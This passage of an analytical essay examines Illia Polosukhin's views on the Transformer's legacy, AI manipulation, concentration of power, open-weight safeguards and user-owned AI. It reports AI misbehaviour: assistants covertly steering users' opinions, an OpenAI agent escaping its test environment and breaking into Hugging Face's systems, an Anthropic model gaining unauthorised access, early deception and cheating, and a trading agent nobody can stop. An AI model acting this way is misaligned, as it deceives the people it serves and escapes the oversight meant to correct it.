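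His prediction was essentially right, although the solution differs from his example. Reasoning models mainly adjust how many tokens they write, and a large model that answers 2 + 2 directly still uses far more computation than it needs.

### The search for a successor

Gomez told the panel that the world needs something better than the Transformer, and that he thought everyone on stage hoped for a replacement. He told VentureBeat afterwards that he had felt this way since the day after the team submitted the paper. He thought models could share many more parameters between layers and other components, which might make them ten times smaller.

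Jones said a new architecture has to be "clearly, obviously better" to replace the Transformer, because a slight improvement won't persuade an entire industry to move. He thought the Transformer probably wasn't the most powerful design available even then. If he is right, it has survived partly because everyone already uses it, and its survival is weaker evidence of its quality than it appears.

According to BlockTempo, Kaiser said the team had missed one of its original goals. They had wanted text to evolve through repeated editing, the way a person revises a draft, instead of appearing one token at a time. He noted that diffusion models, which generate images by refining them over many steps, already work this way.

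Polosukhin's explanation for the lack of a successor is that progress moved elsewhere. On The Stack Overflow Podcast he said that big improvements now come from several places besides architecture, and gave the example of GRPO, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that he called "just one formula". The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. The method then computes how much better or worse than average that answer was:

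Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive values and less likely to write the others. The full method has other terms that keep each update small, but Polosukhin is right that the central idea is simple. He added that people had tried reinforcement learning on language models for years without much success, and that it worked once the underlying models were good enough.

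As far as public information shows, no successor had displaced the Transformer by late 2026. NEAR says in its company history that every major language model is built on the 2017 paper. NEAR benefits from this claim, but few researchers would dispute it. The most serious alternatives are hybrids such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which replaces most of its attention layers with ones that work somewhat like an RNN and need less computation, but keeps full attention in the rest.

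## Risk, inevitability and responsibility in his later accounts

In mid-2024, Polosukhin told Steven Levy of WIRED that the breakthrough "would have happened with or without us", perhaps at another time. He was much more worried about the companies that now control the technology than about having helped to invent it. His interviews in 2025 and 2026 mostly repeat these views in more detail, although he has softened his position on safeguards.

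### Would someone else have invented it?

The argument for inevitability is that the ingredients were public, several groups had reason to combine them, and the hardware favored doing so. These premises hold up well. Attention was already a standard part of translation systems, and in 2016 Uszkoreit had co-written a small model that used it without recurrence. Other teams were trying to replace recurrence with convolutions. Wu and colleagues did so for question answering, and researchers at Facebook posted a convolutional translation model in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper appeared. GPUs were also getting faster, so an architecture that used them fully gained a bigger advantage every year.

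The convolutional work is also the best evidence against the claim, because it shows that other teams who wanted to drop recurrence already had an alternative that worked. They might have spent years improving it. The first versions of the Transformer only matched LSTMs, so another team might have given up on it without Shazeer's additions and months of tuning.

A defender can reply that AI didn't need this exact design. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, argues in *A Positive Vision for the Future* (October 2025) that powerful AI is inevitable because data and computing power are so abundant and many different algorithms can work. If he is right, a convolutional network with some attention added might have led to similar AI. Something about as good as the Transformer would very likely have been developed within a few years.

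The timing of the discovery could still have mattered a lot. In the same interview, Polosukhin recalls that Google's researchers published practically everything in his day, whereas companies now keep their work to themselves. Because the design was published in 2017, it was available to everyone. If a company had discovered it in 2022 instead, it might have kept the design secret and gained the kind of lead that Polosukhin now fears.

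In a CNBC interview that NBC Chicago republished, Polosukhin said that "at the time", letting everyone build on the Transformer "was the right decision". This is slightly at odds with his claim that the discovery was inevitable, because if publishing did a lot of good, the authors' choice to publish made a difference. The two views are compatible if the discovery was inevitable but its free publication wasn't. Publication also gave the method to the companies he now distrusts, but secrecy would have left it with Google alone, which is worse by his own reasoning.

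Inevitability mostly doesn't remove responsibility. If "someone else would have done it" were a complete excuse, nobody would be responsible for anything that several groups were attempting. A better defence is that in 2017 the authors had built a translation system and couldn't foresee most of its uses. This defence is weaker for Polosukhin than for some of his colleagues, since he says he expected rapid progress. Still, expecting capable AI is very different from foreseeing particular harms, and other people decided how to use the technology. He shares responsibility for what followed, good and bad, but it's hard to see much to blame him for.

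### Profit and manipulation

Polosukhin told Levy that companies need more money to train better models, that better models are better at manipulating people, and that companies can tune them to bring in more revenue. He concluded that a company under pressure to make money will end up with a product that manipulates its users.

On The Cognitive Revolution in September 2025, he gave the example of a user telling ChatGPT to argue subtly for some position, such as voting for a candidate the user dislikes, during a conversation about something else. According to Polosukhin, the chatbot then starts to shift the emphasis of its answers. The same instruction could already be in the system prompt, the text that an operator gives a model before the conversation begins, and users wouldn't know. He thinks the danger will grow as people come to see the world through an AI assistant that has all their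 personal information.

The example shows that a model can manipulate someone on request, but it doesn't show that companies make models do so. Profit can also discourage manipulation, because a business that pays for an assistant will probably cancel the contract if it discovers that the assistant has been steering its staff. The argument is most convincing for products funded by advertising or sales commissions, where the company earns more when users' choices change.

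One reply, implied by Polosukhin's example, is that customers can't punish manipulation they never notice. This is a good reason to let outsiders check what a model was trained on and what instructions it is running under, but a weaker reason to change who owns it, because new owners may want money too. He told Levy that a system owned by everybody would have no one demanding more revenue each year, and compared it to Bitcoin. But in the plan he described in 2025, holders of a model's tokens receive a share of its earnings, so they would want its revenue to grow, much as shareholders do.

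His remedy also protects only the AI's owner. Labenz asked him whether a personal AI should lie when it negotiates for its owner. Polosukhin answered that an honest AI wouldn't stop a dishonest owner, who could give it false information, so developers "may as well just align with the person". He expects a community to update the rules as problems appear, but until then the AI might still manipulate other people on its owner's behalf.

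### Self-improving AI in one company's hands

The argument about concentration of power has four steps:

1. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself.
2. One company owns the system and keeps it closed.
3. Each improvement speeds up the next, so competitors fall further behind.
4. The owner ends up with an enormous share of wealth and power.

Levy reported that Uszkoreit agreed with Polosukhin about this danger. Polosukhin had made a broader version of the argument shortly before in a company post, *User-Owned AI is NEAR* (2024). He wrote that he didn't want "a few mega-corporations" to control intelligence, which he called the most powerful human resource.

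The third step is the easiest to doubt, because competitors have so far caught up quickly with whoever was first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes open models as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. If competitors can copy each advance within months, the leader gets rich without gaining the power to rule.

However, a free model still needs expensive computers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues that a company that controls access to computing power can decide whose models compete and which start-ups grow. Self-improvement would make this worse, since the company with the most chips could run the most AI researchers. Polosukhin's broader claim therefore seems easier to defend than the one he gave Levy, because a handful of companies could hold far too much power even if none of them ever got far ahead of the rest.

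The danger that a few owners will control AI that does what they want is different from the danger that AI will do things nobody wants, whoever owns it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the outlet lists early signs of deception and cheating among them. Artifacts' *Open it up* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

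Spreading ownership would help with the first danger but might make the second worse. NEAR has launched a trading agent with $10,000, and Polosukhin said in September 2025 that "we cannot stop" it. By then it had made about $4,000 by trading on Twitter sentiment. Labenz said that agents nobody can take back made him nervous, and asked what would happen with a billion of them.

Polosukhin answered that an agent needs contracts to do anything in the physical world, and that courts could enforce those contracts against it. He also thinks it's easier to restrict what an AI can do than to police what it thinks. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on the restrictions working, and the agent in the OpenAI case got out of a closed test environment.

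When Labenz suggested a month later that some models already seem to have interests of their own, Polosukhin replied that behaviour depends on training. He wants models to be "farm to table", with every ingredient known. This would help researchers find the cause of bad behaviour, but it wouldn't let them predict all of it, because developers who know exactly what went into their models are still surprised by how they behave.

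### Safeguards and open models

Polosukhin told Levy that safety is "just a masquerade" for limiting what models can do. He reasons that people can get around the safeguards on every closed model, so the safeguards don't stop anyone determined to do harm. He concludes that open models are no worse and have the advantage that outsiders can examine them. In October 2025 he went further, calling misuse an "excuse" and suggesting that companies admit they keep models closed because they are "making a ton of money on it". He added that a determined group could also steal a closed model.

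Safeguards can be useful even if every one of them eventually fails, because getting past them takes time and skill, and many would-be attackers have little of either. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight models will probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. Polosukhin has since partly conceded the point, describing filters in the October 2025 interview as "slowing things a little bit down", which is less dismissive than "masquerade". A delay can be very valuable against a spreading infection or a fast-moving attack.

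The second objection is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Labenz raised this with Polosukhin, using the example of a biological attack. A company that runs its own model can switch it off for everyone while it investigates, but the developer of a downloadable model can't. Polosukhin called the off switch hiding one's head in the sand, and said society should build defences that work whatever the attacker uses. He suggested pathogen scanners in air-conditioning systems and faster mRNA vaccines, and pointed out that natural viruses are a threat anyway.

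He is right that the world has neglected these defences, and his reply gives a good reason to build them. But it gives hardly any reason to give up the off switch before they exist, because they would take years to install, while a company could turn off a model the same day. He also granted that pathogens are probably the hardest threat to design around.

How carefully developers test open models also matters. *Beyond the Binary* found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, with no commonly adopted standards. The Centre for Future Generations cites DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released open-weight models without presenting evaluations comparable to those for a similar earlier release. Outsiders can examine such models, as Polosukhin says, but only after release, when the models can no longer be withdrawn.

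The break-ins by OpenAI's agent and Anthropic's model show that a company can keep its AI closed and still lose control of it. According to Artifacts, several industry leaders responded to the OpenAI incident by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open AI technology for defence. This fits Polosukhin's view that the best answer is to strengthen the targets.

Openness lets more people check for errors, which is a better argument for it than the weakness of safeguards. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that "Safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Closed labs can offer some of this by giving outside researchers access, but they choose the researchers and the terms. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated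 Power*, reject the choice between a few dominant labs and powerful open models without adequate oversight. That seems right, since a developer can open some models and hold back others according to the harm each could do if misused.

Polosukhin's own plans for AI fall somewhere in between. In October 2025 he described models that run inside a protected "vault", where a community could vote to leave dangerous material out of the training data and to block answers about biological weapons. Keeping a model only in the vault would preserve some of the control that is lost when people can download it. So in practice he accepts the kind of safeguard he had played down to Levy, provided that a company doesn't decide on it alone.

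### Regulators and user-owned AI

Polosukhin has little faith in regulators. He told Levy that even engineers struggle to judge from a model's parameters whether it has a good margin of safety, so officials would have to rely on the companies. He added that big companies know how to get their own people onto the committees. In September 2025 he called the US Food and Drug Administration a "middleman", because it decides whether a medicine is safe on average, while a personal AI could work out whether it is safe for one patient. The worry about expertise is fair, though a government can hire experts or pay outside ones. The medical example is much weaker, because a personal AI would need trial data, and drug companies run large trials mainly because regulators demand them.

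His remedy is user-owned AI, which runs on open, decentralized infrastructure and serves its users instead of one company. In TWIML's *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin* (2025), he describes a three-part approach to trust. The first part is open training, which lets people look for hidden biases and for "sleeper agents", models with behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The second is verifiable inference, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic certificate that a particular model ran on the user's input, while hiding the data from the machine's owner. Polosukhin says this slows the system by at most 5%. The third is formal verification, which proves mathematically, each time someone calls on an agent, that its actions will stay within stated limits. The second part is the most practical today, although users still have to trust the chip makers.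 Proofs work well for payments on a blockchain, but Polosukhin admits that real-world events, such as a ship sinking with its cargo, require probabilities and insurance instead.

He hasn't convincingly explained who would pay for training. Labenz cited an estimate of $160 million for NEAR's planned model, and Polosukhin said only that the cost was falling. He proposes issuing a separate token for each model to people who contribute computing power, data or research, who would then share the revenue. The plan doesn't explain who covers the electricity and hardware if the model fails, and contributors may not want to take that risk against companies that can spend billions. For now, NEAR AI, the company he founded, offers access to leading open-weight models, so it can avoid most of this expense by building on models that others have trained. Other supporters of shared AI look to public money.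 *AI as commons* lists public funding as one of four foundations for democratic AI, and Graham, in *Open Source Is Mischief*, describes Current AI, a partnership launched in 2025 in which governments, foundations and companies fund AI for the public interest.

Polosukhin also has a commercial interest in these arguments. He signed the 2024 post as co-founder of NEAR and chief executive of its foundation, and the post presents NEAR as the future home of user-owned AI. In February 2026, NEAR AI (2026) launched a marketplace for confidential computing and IronClaw, a system for running AI agents securely. A month later he warned on Bankless' *Illia Polosukhin* (2026) that OpenClaw, another agent system, sends users' access keys to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, in an episode that presented IronClaw as the solution. This does not make him insincere, and CNBC reported that he already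 supported open source at Google, before he had a commercial interest in it. But he attributes his rivals' caution to the money they make from closed models, and by the same standard his warnings about them need independent support.
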